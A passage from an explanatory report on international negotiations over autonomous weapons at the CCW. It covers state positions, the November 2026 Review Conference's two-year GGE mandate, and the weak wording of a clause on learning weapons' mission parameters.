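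The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing, and wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements.

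Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans. Its delegate said that human control is important, that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. Under this approach, one state might require an engineer to test every update to a learning weapon, while another might consider it enough that a person had switched the learning on.

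In a brief statement, China welcomed the report, supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It did not mention evolution or repeat the proposal to ban unacceptable weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables from governments that wanted a treaty. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons, which showed wide political support.

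At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The group's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, does not mention that the count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

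The United States objected to a treaty obligation and preferred voluntary norms. Its own directive already regulates changes to weapons, so it does not necessarily reject the idea behind the clause on learning. Russia raised procedural objections and argued again that IHL already governs these weapons.

On 21 November the parties gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They kept Schialer's two-year period but not the commitment to a protocol. The GGE is to recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide only after the drafting is finished. Switzerland's Julien Thöni, who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward" under the consensus rule. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay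 in banning autonomous weapons that target people.

The legal form of the clause on mission parameters matters, but its wording matters more, because the clause's weakness on target types would remain in either a protocol or a non-binding framework. A protocol could change "should" to "must" for the states that joined it, but states can be party to the CCW without accepting every protocol, so those most reluctant to accept limits on learning could stay out. A non-binding framework might attract more of these states, but they would have no legal duty to comply.

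Delegates have the next two years to fix this, for example by extending the clause to cover any change to the set of objects a weapon will attack. Turkey has already stated on record that it does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument. The parties will again need consensus in 2028, so a single state could block a protocol even if all the others agreed on the text.
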